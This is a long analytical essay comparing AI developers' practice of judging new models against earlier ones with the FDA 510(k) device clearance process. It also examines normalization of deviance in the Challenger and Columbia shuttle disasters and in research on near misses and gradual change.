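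The chain failed for two reasons. The first was that nobody had ever shown the original devices to be safe. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that being no worse than a predecessor is reassuring only if the predecessor was good, and a new device can inherit the old one's flaws. The paper cites one estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a predicate that its maker had recalled.

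The second was that the comparison covered only selected features. The ASR XL combined a porous surface, metal-on-metal contact and an unusually large head. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some predicates for the large head came from partial hip replacements, in which the metal moves against the patient's cartilage rather than a metal cup. A developer would make a similar mistake if it compared a model's knowledge of biology with one predecessor and its ability to work alone with another, because the danger may lie in the combination.

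Chains like this are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. The changes along a chain can be drastic. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test that identifies where a tumour came from. The FDA cleared it by comparison with software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, which it had cleared by comparison with a kit that screens for illegal drugs. All three used a computer program to compare samples with a database. Each step may have seemed acceptable to its reviewers, but surely nobody would have accepted a direct comparison between the cancer test and the drug-screening kit.

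Anthropic's chains are much shorter. Opus 4.8 was one step away from Mythos Preview, which had gone through expert red-teaming and uplift trials, and Opus 5 was one step away from a model that Anthropic had assessed the month before. Under the policy, the comparison is also with the most capable model already analysed, not just the latest, which prevents drift as long as the new model really is no more capable. Anthropic tests every model afresh to some degree, whereas the FDA cleared the ASR XL without any clinical data. The hip implant shows what could go wrong if each model became the benchmark for the next, but it does not describe what Anthropic did in 2026.

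### The case for comparison

Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves effort that developers can use elsewhere. Uplift trials and red-teaming need scarce experts, and Anthropic released several models a year that were weaker than one it had already tested thoroughly. Anthropic says it skips such work on models that do not push the frontier because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This was almost certainly true for Opus 4.8, though a full set of trials would have made its system card more impressive.

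Comparing a new model with a previous one also directs attention to what has changed. Anthropic expected Opus 4.8 to score below Mythos Preview, so the two results that didn't fit this pattern stood out and were investigated. A comparison is also often more accurate than an absolute judgment, because two models can take the same test under the same conditions, and many errors in the test then affect both and cancel out. Anthropic has admitted that it does not know how scores translate into real danger, but it can judge that one model is weaker than another without knowing this.

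Inherited verdicts can also favour caution. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Opus 5 could help people with basic training make known weapons. It treated the model as able to do so, and applied the corresponding safeguards, because Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models it had already treated that way. A fresh look at the ambiguous evidence might have led to less caution.

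Some critics of 510(k) clearance object to any comparison with a flawed predecessor, while others object only for high-risk and complex devices. The narrower view seems right for AI models too. Comparison works well when a model is clearly weaker than one that was assessed thoroughly and recently, but badly when the model matches or exceeds its reference, is close to a threshold, and a mistake would have severe consequences. Opus 5 was closer to the second case on weapons, so an uplift trial would have been more useful for it than for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not run one for either model.

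## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch decision

When people judge each new case by the last one, their standard can change as well as their estimate. Over more than four years, NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, though no such damage should ever have occurred. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a booster joint, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

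The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which she published in 1996 and reissued in 2015 with a new preface.

### Vaughan's account of the process

Vaughan summarises her findings in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997). By "normalized" she means that engineers and managers at first saw some piece of information as a sign of danger, then reconsidered it and officially reinterpreted it as acceptable. In her book she found the same sequence repeating for years:

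1. Inspectors found a sign of danger, such as a burned seal.
2. The people responsible for the boosters officially recognised it as a possible danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

The damage the group accepted in one round became the baseline for the next. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the most important, because until then the group had expected no damage. Later decisions each went only slightly further, and the people making them saw the overall direction only in hindsight.

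Normalization of deviance differs from rule-breaking, in which people know the standard and ignore it. In Vaughan's reading of the record, the booster engineers and managers followed their procedures. Every shuttle came back with problems and nobody could remove all the risk, so NASA had a written process for deciding which risks were acceptable. The group did the analysis it required and believed the result.

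The booster engineers kept looking for problems instead of becoming complacent. They fired test motors, cut pieces out of seals to see when they would leak, and built a mathematical model of the damage. This work made the normalization of deviance harder to notice, because every decision to fly had an engineering argument behind it.

Normalization is harder to distinguish from the justified relaxing of a rule that was too strict. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, gives an example from the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. A cracked blade takes time to break, so the FAA was considering a rule that would let manufacturers take some of that time into account, but only if they had thoroughly tested the materials and analysed the cracks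 with known models, within a known range of experience.

The shuttle engine met none of these conditions, but NASA relaxed its rule anyway. It first required test engines to run without failure for twice the time it was certifying. It later limited some blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody knew whether they did. A run of safe flights is not a good reason to relax a limit, because it does not explain why the limit was too strict.

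### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. According to *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings, so they expected no erosion. NASA also required the joint to be fail-safe, so the secondary ring had to hold if the primary ring leaked.

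Engineers had reason to doubt the secondary ring four years before the first shuttle flew. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

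Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal once a booster had reached 40% of its maximum expected pressure, and they reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle. NASA waived the fail-safe requirement in March 1983, a week before a launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA did this to let the launch go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied it. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but extreme cases, and kept citing it as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

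That damage began on the second shuttle flight. The main events were these:

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion of 0.053 inches in a field joint | Not reported at the top-level review for the next flight |
| STS-6, April 1983 | 67°F | Signs of heat on the primary rings in both nozzle joints | Not mentioned at the review for the next flight |
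| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted, on the basis of a calculated maximum |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed, with erosion of 0.171 inches; erosion of the secondary ring | Formal launch constraint, waived for every later flight |
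| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints | Not mentioned at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | No O-ring problem in Challenger's readiness papers |

The deepest erosion in a field joint when Challenger launched was still the 0.053 inches recorded in 1981. But damage had become more common, affecting all but one of the nine flights in 1985, and NASA had accepted new kinds of it. After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA now had a numerical limit for damage it had not expected at all, and the margin between the two figures was about 5%.

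NASA caused some of the damage with its own leak test. Technicians forced air into the joint to check that the rings would seal, and this blew holes in the putty that could later let hot gas reach the rings. At a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 12% of flights had problems in a nozzle joint. The share rose to 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection, but they thought it was more important to make sure the rings sealed.

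Accepting more O-ring erosion was reasonable if the erosion was harmless. Vaughan points out that engineers had predicted the increase, so each new case seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. This helps explain why they were not more alarmed in 1985.

The coldest flight so far, 51-C, should have made NASA and Thiokol less confident. It launched after several nights of extreme cold in Florida, and soot blackened the grease behind its primary O-rings. Vaughan calls this a weak signal, because many things could damage an O-ring and nobody expected such weather to return. But the next month Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made leakage past the primary O-ring more likely. Thiokol's 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

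Thiokol's tests that spring supported the concern about cold. The engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The damage on 51-B was more than twice the 0.070 inches that Thiokol's latest model allowed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, which was supposed to hold up flights until somebody had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for Challenger's flight and each of the six before it. Mulloy explained that the model applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one never had. He thought the putty had hidden the fault during a leak test at too low a pressure.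 Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that such a bad prediction for the nozzle joint should have made NASA doubt its prediction for the field joints. Mulloy's explanation may have been correct for that ring, but it meant the calculated maximum was of little use unless NASA could be sure that every ring would seal.

By now some engineers were very worried. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned his vice president in a memo that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. The following month Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying.

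In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request at Thiokol, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch.

### Feynman and the "safety factor of three"

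The erosion on shuttle flight 51-C reached a depth of about a third of the O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one radius. NASA officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term "safety factor." Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge then has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The extra strength was meant to cover unknown loads and hidden flaws, and something unknown has already used it up.

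The experiment showed that a damaged ring could still seal. But NASA also needed to know how deep the next erosion could be, and it did not understand why erosion was deep on some flights and absent on others. Feynman saw no reason why the erosion could not be three times worse next time.

NASA had a model that predicted the erosion, but Feynman found that it relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, with erosion proportional to the heat raised to the power of 0.58. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion could easily be twice the prediction even if the rest of the model was right. Some inputs were also uncertain, such as the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the putty.

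Feynman compared the reliance on past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance that the shuttle's first 24 flights would all be safe was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3, far too little to settle a thousandfold disagreement.

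### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 22°F at dawn the next day and 26°F at 9:38 a.m., the planned launch time. When Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the cold, Bob Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, called a meeting. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, asked the company's engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted this to be an engineering decision. The Commission reconstructs what followed, largely from testimony, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*.

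The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol with NASA staff at Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring is harder and moves into the gap more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the secondary ring would probably seal if the primary ring did not. After that, the joint opened and the secondary ring was less likely to seal. He feared that cold would delay the primary ring until it was too late for the secondary ring to help.

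Someone on the call objected that soot had also got past the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

NASA's managers did not like the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the established reasons for flying. He recalled saying, in effect, that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

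Mulloy had some grounds for questioning the limit. Thiokol had chosen 53°F because it was the lowest temperature in its flight experience, without showing that the joint became unsafe just below it. O-rings had also sealed in two tests at 30°F, although these used a test device, not a real joint. McDonald, who opposed the launch, could see why NASA might dispute 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would hardly cool in a few hours, however cold the joints became.

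Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst previous erosion, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Tests had shown a ring sealing with 0.125 inches missing, which is only about 2.4 times the 0.053 inches eroded on STS-2.

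At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that its evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept urging the NASA managers at Kennedy to delay, but they did not tell the two most senior shuttle officials about Thiokol's objections.

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas in a normal review they had to prove it was safe. Lund agreed, saying that Marshall had always challenged him to show that the boosters were ready, but that evening he was trying to prove they would not work. He could not, and realised only days later that the roles had changed.

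It was probably impossible to prove that the cold would make any given field joint leak. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that even on Challenger, five of the six seals did not fail. The most anyone could have shown was that the risk was too high, and because the evidence was inconclusive, the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof.

### The flights missing from the comparison

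The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. Their charts gave a history of O-ring damage, and according to the Commission, managers compared the temperatures only of flights with damage. Seven earlier flights had damage or signs of heat in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Among these flights alone, temperature does not seem to matter much, because they are spread across most of the temperature range.

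This comparison leaves out the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above. The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The condition of the boosters on one of those twenty is unknown because they sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 remaining flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(19,3)/C(23,7), or about 0.4%.

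The leak test could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights took place after NASA raised the test pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. But among the fifteen flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1%. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. Still, bench tests had already given a physical reason to expect more damage in the cold.

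The full record also resolves the objection about 61-A. One damaged flight at 75°F shows that warm joints can have problems, but it provides very little evidence about whether problems are more common in the cold.

The Commission thought that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Four flights are too few to support that conclusion, since a true damage rate of 50% would produce damage on all four about 6% of the time. Damage was also much more common than disaster. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

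These figures are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and no joint had ever failed completely. But a risk anywhere near 13% was unacceptable. At that level of risk, Challenger could well have survived. NASA would then have had a successful flight at 31°F, and the next engineer to object to a cold launch would have had to explain why that flight didn't show that cold launches were safe.

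### Mistake or misconduct

The Commission blamed both the long acceptance of damage and the decisions made the night before launch. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". In its chapter on the launch decision, it concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

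Boisjoly put more weight on pressure. He testified that he felt it in the tone of NASA's comments, and that no engineer in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. The Online Ethics Center records his view that Mason pressed for the launch. McDonald told NASA's managers that night that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range.

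Vaughan had expected to write about misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report had made her picture "amoral, calculating managers". After reading the original documents in the National Archives, she concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who thought they were acting properly.

She gives several reasons in her 1997 summary. The engineers who opposed this launch had repeatedly recommended earlier flights despite the damage. Some engineers favoured launching Challenger, but the Commission called only opponents to testify. All but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers. If NASA's managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

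The afternoon launch window is good evidence that nobody knowingly risked the crew's lives to save a few hours. It does not show that the managers weighed the warning fairly, and an afternoon launch at 50°F would still have been below Thiokol's limit. Vaughan and Boisjoly also disagree less about the engineers than they seem to. Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues later said they would have supported the launch, and they could have held that view during the meeting without saying so.

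Vaughan is less convincing when she says that NASA's managers followed every launch rule. The Commission found that NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that Marshall did not report this one. Mulloy maintained that the dispute with Thiokol could be settled at his own level because it involved no violation of a formal launch criterion. He may have sincerely read the rules that way, but the reading also suited his wish to launch.

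Vaughan accepts that there was pressure. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so everyone knew the schedule mattered. NASA's engineering culture also demanded numbers and distrusted intuition. The engineers had numbers to support flying with eroded O-rings, but on the night before the launch Boisjoly had mostly photographs and a physical argument. In Vaughan's view, this explains how conscientious people could dismiss him without being ordered to.

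Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch much better than misconduct does. Misconduct would require an implausible number of dishonest people, because there were so many separate approvals, several of them from engineers who later tried to stop the Challenger launch. Her account also explains why NASA could lose another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after what she describes as a similar gradual slide, even though many of the people had changed.

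The Commission and Boisjoly are more persuasive about the final night. Thiokol recommended against the launch, its customer objected, and within about an hour Thiokol reversed itself without any new flight data. The managers' sincerity does not make the pressure irrelevant, because people can honestly come to believe what suits them. Lund's testimony fits both accounts. Marshall's reaction led Lund to accept, without noticing, a burden of proof that he would normally have placed on the other side.

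## Columbia, near misses and gradual change

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle to a kind of damage it had come to accept. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, breaching the heat shield on its front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, it broke up and its crew of seven died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) used Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance, for the way NASA had come to accept falling foam. Unlike O-ring damage, which became more common and took new forms, foam loss stayed roughly constant over the shuttle's lifetime. NASA's standard for foam slipped even though the damage wasn't getting steadily worse.

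### How foam became a maintenance problem

Foam kept ice from forming on the tank, which held extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. NASA's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. They required the heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot.

The shuttle failed to meet these requirements on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles afterward. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known how much debris to expect. By 2003 NASA had usable images from 79 of 113 missions, and foam visibly came off on 65 of those 79. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

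NASA could formally declare such a problem an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to fix it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA had decided to tolerate, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. Managers increasingly confused these two labels. They also called some damage "in-family", meaning that it was within NASA's experience and NASA believed it understood the cause.

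| Flight | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | Lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without addressing the cause |
| STS-42, January 1992 | 159 hits on the heat shield | Launched the next shuttle before closing the anomaly |
| STS-50, June 1992 | Largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another said it was not a safety issue |
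| STS-56, April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area | "In-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, outside normal experience | Tried fixes over nine flights, then declared the shedding "acceptable" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece, which hit a booster | Did not declare an anomaly |

As with the O-rings, the "in-family" label made accepted damage the baseline for the next decision. Similarly, the fixes after STS-87 only brought shedding back to its usual level, but NASA closed the anomaly as though that level met the requirement.

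NASA had also received a clear warning in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 dents in the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a whole tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later told the Board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA changed the nose-cap material and closed the issue, although the team that investigated the damage had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris in general.

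A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck gave serious support to treating foam as a minor risk, but it covered only damage to the shuttle's tiles. They estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle on about one mission in 1,000, and attributed some 40% of that risk to debris. This implies a debris risk of about 1 in 2,500, far below the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for the shuttle as a whole. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's front edge. Shuttle managers believed, without much evidence, that foam could not break those panels.

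### STS-112 and the space station deadline

The foam that fell from STS-112 came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. It left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the insulation on a booster ring. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss from this ramp that it knew about. Shuttle managers instead gave the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight, STS-107, so NASA planned to launch twice before it had an answer.

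The Board later found that the left ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 missions with good enough images, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one more foam loss in two flights was about 19% (1 − 0.9²). NASA's safety office told the STS-113 launch review that there was a 99% chance of no foam loss from the same area. In its calculation, the office left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about and assumed that the right ramp, which no one had seen shed foam, was as likely to shed it as the left.

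The tank office's case for launching was also weak. The office said that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false, and that experienced workers had applied the foam, which was also true of the ramps that failed. It added that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. Three harmless losses are very little evidence that such losses were safe. Even if each had a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were harmless.

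Officials at the review objected to the phrase "not a safety-of-flight issue" and insisted on "accepted risk". The new wording was more honest, but STS-113 launched with the same foam. Linda Ham, who later chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, attended the review and raised no objection. During Columbia's mission, she wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is".

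NASA was under pressure to keep launching because it had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of Congress and the White House if it missed the date. Meeting the deadline required ten flights in less than sixteen months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. STS-113 also had to collect a station crew who would otherwise exceed their 180-day limit in orbit.

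Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, while many employees said there was. The Board believed the employees, but it wrote only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" the decision in its formal finding about STS-112. That caution is sensible, since NASA had been downgrading foam damage for a decade before anyone set the Node 2 date.

### The assessment during Columbia's flight

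The day after launch, NASA's photo analysts noticed the foam strike. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Engineers estimated that the foam had hit the wing at about 500 miles per hour.

To estimate the damage, Boeing engineers used Crater, an equation that uses the size, density and speed of debris to predict how deeply it will penetrate a tile. Boeing had fitted Crater to tests with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large as the largest of those projectiles. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it for this estimate.

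The Crater equation predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers argued that the damage would be less severe because the equation had overestimated damage in tests and ignored the tile's denser bottom layer. Both points were true, but nobody had tested whether a tile could withstand such a large object.

For the carbon panels, the engineers used a similar equation based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. In both cases, an unreliable model gave an alarming result, and the engineers adjusted it to be more reassuring. This could be seen as asymmetric scrutiny, although they knew how uncertain their answer was and wanted photographs of the wing.

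NASA staff made three separate requests for images, and two managers contacted the Defense Department, which had telescopes and other equipment that might have shown the damage. On 22 January, Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known the engineers assessing the damage wanted the images, but she had not asked them.

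A manager then told the engineers that they could have images only if they had a "mandatory need". They could not establish that need because they had to see the damage to show that it was dangerous. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. The Board concluded that managers had made engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Boisjoly and Lund had described after Challenger.

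Ham also doubted that NASA could do anything about serious damage. If she was right, images would have been of little use. After the accident, NASA studied this question at the Board's request and found that Columbia's crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, and that workers could have had Atlantis ready to collect them by 10 February. For a rescue, NASA would have had to discover the damage early, prepare Atlantis without setbacks and expose a second crew to the same foam risk. But even a modest chance of rescue would have justified losing a few hours of experiments to take the images.

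The engineers asked for better evidence about the damage to Columbia but did not get it. Without it, they reported on 24 January that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, though they stressed its large uncertainties. Managers heard a short spoken summary and agreed that the damage would only require repairs after landing. They did not overrule engineers who knew that Columbia was doomed, and by 26 January Rocha had accepted the analysis too.

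### What had changed since Challenger

NASA reorganised after Challenger, but the changes did not last or did not go far enough. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), inadequate concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned by 2003. During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the important meetings but asked almost no questions. NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger but never gave it the direct authority over safety that the Challenger commission had recommended. The Board wanted to fix this weakness with an independent technical authority.

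The Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also blamed people outside the agency. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA kept an ambitious schedule.

The decisions themselves were quite different. NASA could have kept Challenger's crew safe by delaying the launch. Columbia was already damaged when managers had to decide whether to investigate, and they thought they had few options if the damage was serious.

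The STS-113 review is a closer equivalent to the Challenger launch decision. It also influenced the later assessment of the strike on Columbia, because it gave managers a recent official judgment that NASA could fly with foam loss. If they had called the strike dangerous, they would have contradicted a review that many of them had taken part in, and they might have had to delay the next flight, which was about a month away. Anchoring and motivated reasoning would both have favoured the conclusion that the strike was not dangerous.

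The shuttle's history cannot show how much each bias contributed. In addition, investigators study disasters and rarely examine the many cases in which an organisation was right to relax a rule. Experiments can isolate one influence at a time, though usually with much lower stakes.

### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. The 1988 flight of Atlantis was an obvious one, and every loss of foam from the bipod ramp was arguably another. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that organisations learn little from such events because they count them as successes.

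In their first study, participants read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded without trouble, survived a serious fault by luck, or failed because of the fault. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed. The participants included NASA staff and contractors as well as students, so professional experience of spaceflight evidently did not remove the effect.

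The second part of the research tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it. Their instructions gave a 95% chance of a severe storm and a 40% chance that such a storm would wreck the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of disaster. The materials that Dillon and Tinsley published show that one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The researchers reported in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article that about 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

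This large difference would be partly reasonable if participants did not fully trust the 40% figure. For example, if someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, then after the rover survives three storms, the lower figure becomes about 3.4 times as likely as the higher one (0.9³/0.6³), and the expected chance of wheel failure falls from 25% to about 17%. If the 40% figure is reliable, however, past survival should not change the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an alternative explanation, but favoured the view that near misses make a risk feel smaller even when people know the statistics.

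Unlike the rover's operators, NASA had no trustworthy estimate of the foam risk, so its safe flights did count as evidence. But that evidence was mostly about small pieces of foam hitting tiles, and was much weaker for large pieces hitting the carbon panels.

Near misses can make people more cautious as well as more complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

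Some evidence from outside the laboratory shows the same pattern. In a 2016 analysis of US airlines between 1990 and 2007, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved their safety after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This evidence is useful because the airlines made real decisions, while the experiments mostly asked people to imagine one. Still, much of the research comes from the same few people, and airlines that recognise danger may also be better managed in other ways.

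The difference in how people see a near miss could explain why Atlantis's crew inspected their shuttle in 1988 and Columbia's did not. The Atlantis crew saw the damage through a camera on a robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on this flight, so managers had only blurred film of the foam strike, which they compared with earlier strikes that had ended safely.

### Experiments on gradual change

The best-known experiment on gradual worsening concerns dishonesty. In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman asked participants to approve or reject another person's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. Participants could earn more by approving high estimates. For some, the estimates became inflated gradually over many rounds, and for others they jumped to the inflated level. Participants were more willing to approve inflated estimates when the change was gradual.

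The setting resembles an auditor's job, and the finding fits Vaughan's account well. But in 2023, the research blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had tampered with data in four of Gino's other papers. Harvard found that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. The case does not show that the 2009 paper's data are false, but it does mean that the finding should carry little weight without independent support.

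Independent support is mixed. In 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether people slide gradually into bribery. In four experiments, participants were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first committed smaller acts. This contradicts the simple idea that small steps always lead people further. But these participants were deciding how to act, whereas Gino and Bazerman's were judging somebody else, and people might notice their own repeated wrongdoing more readily than a drift in another person's figures.

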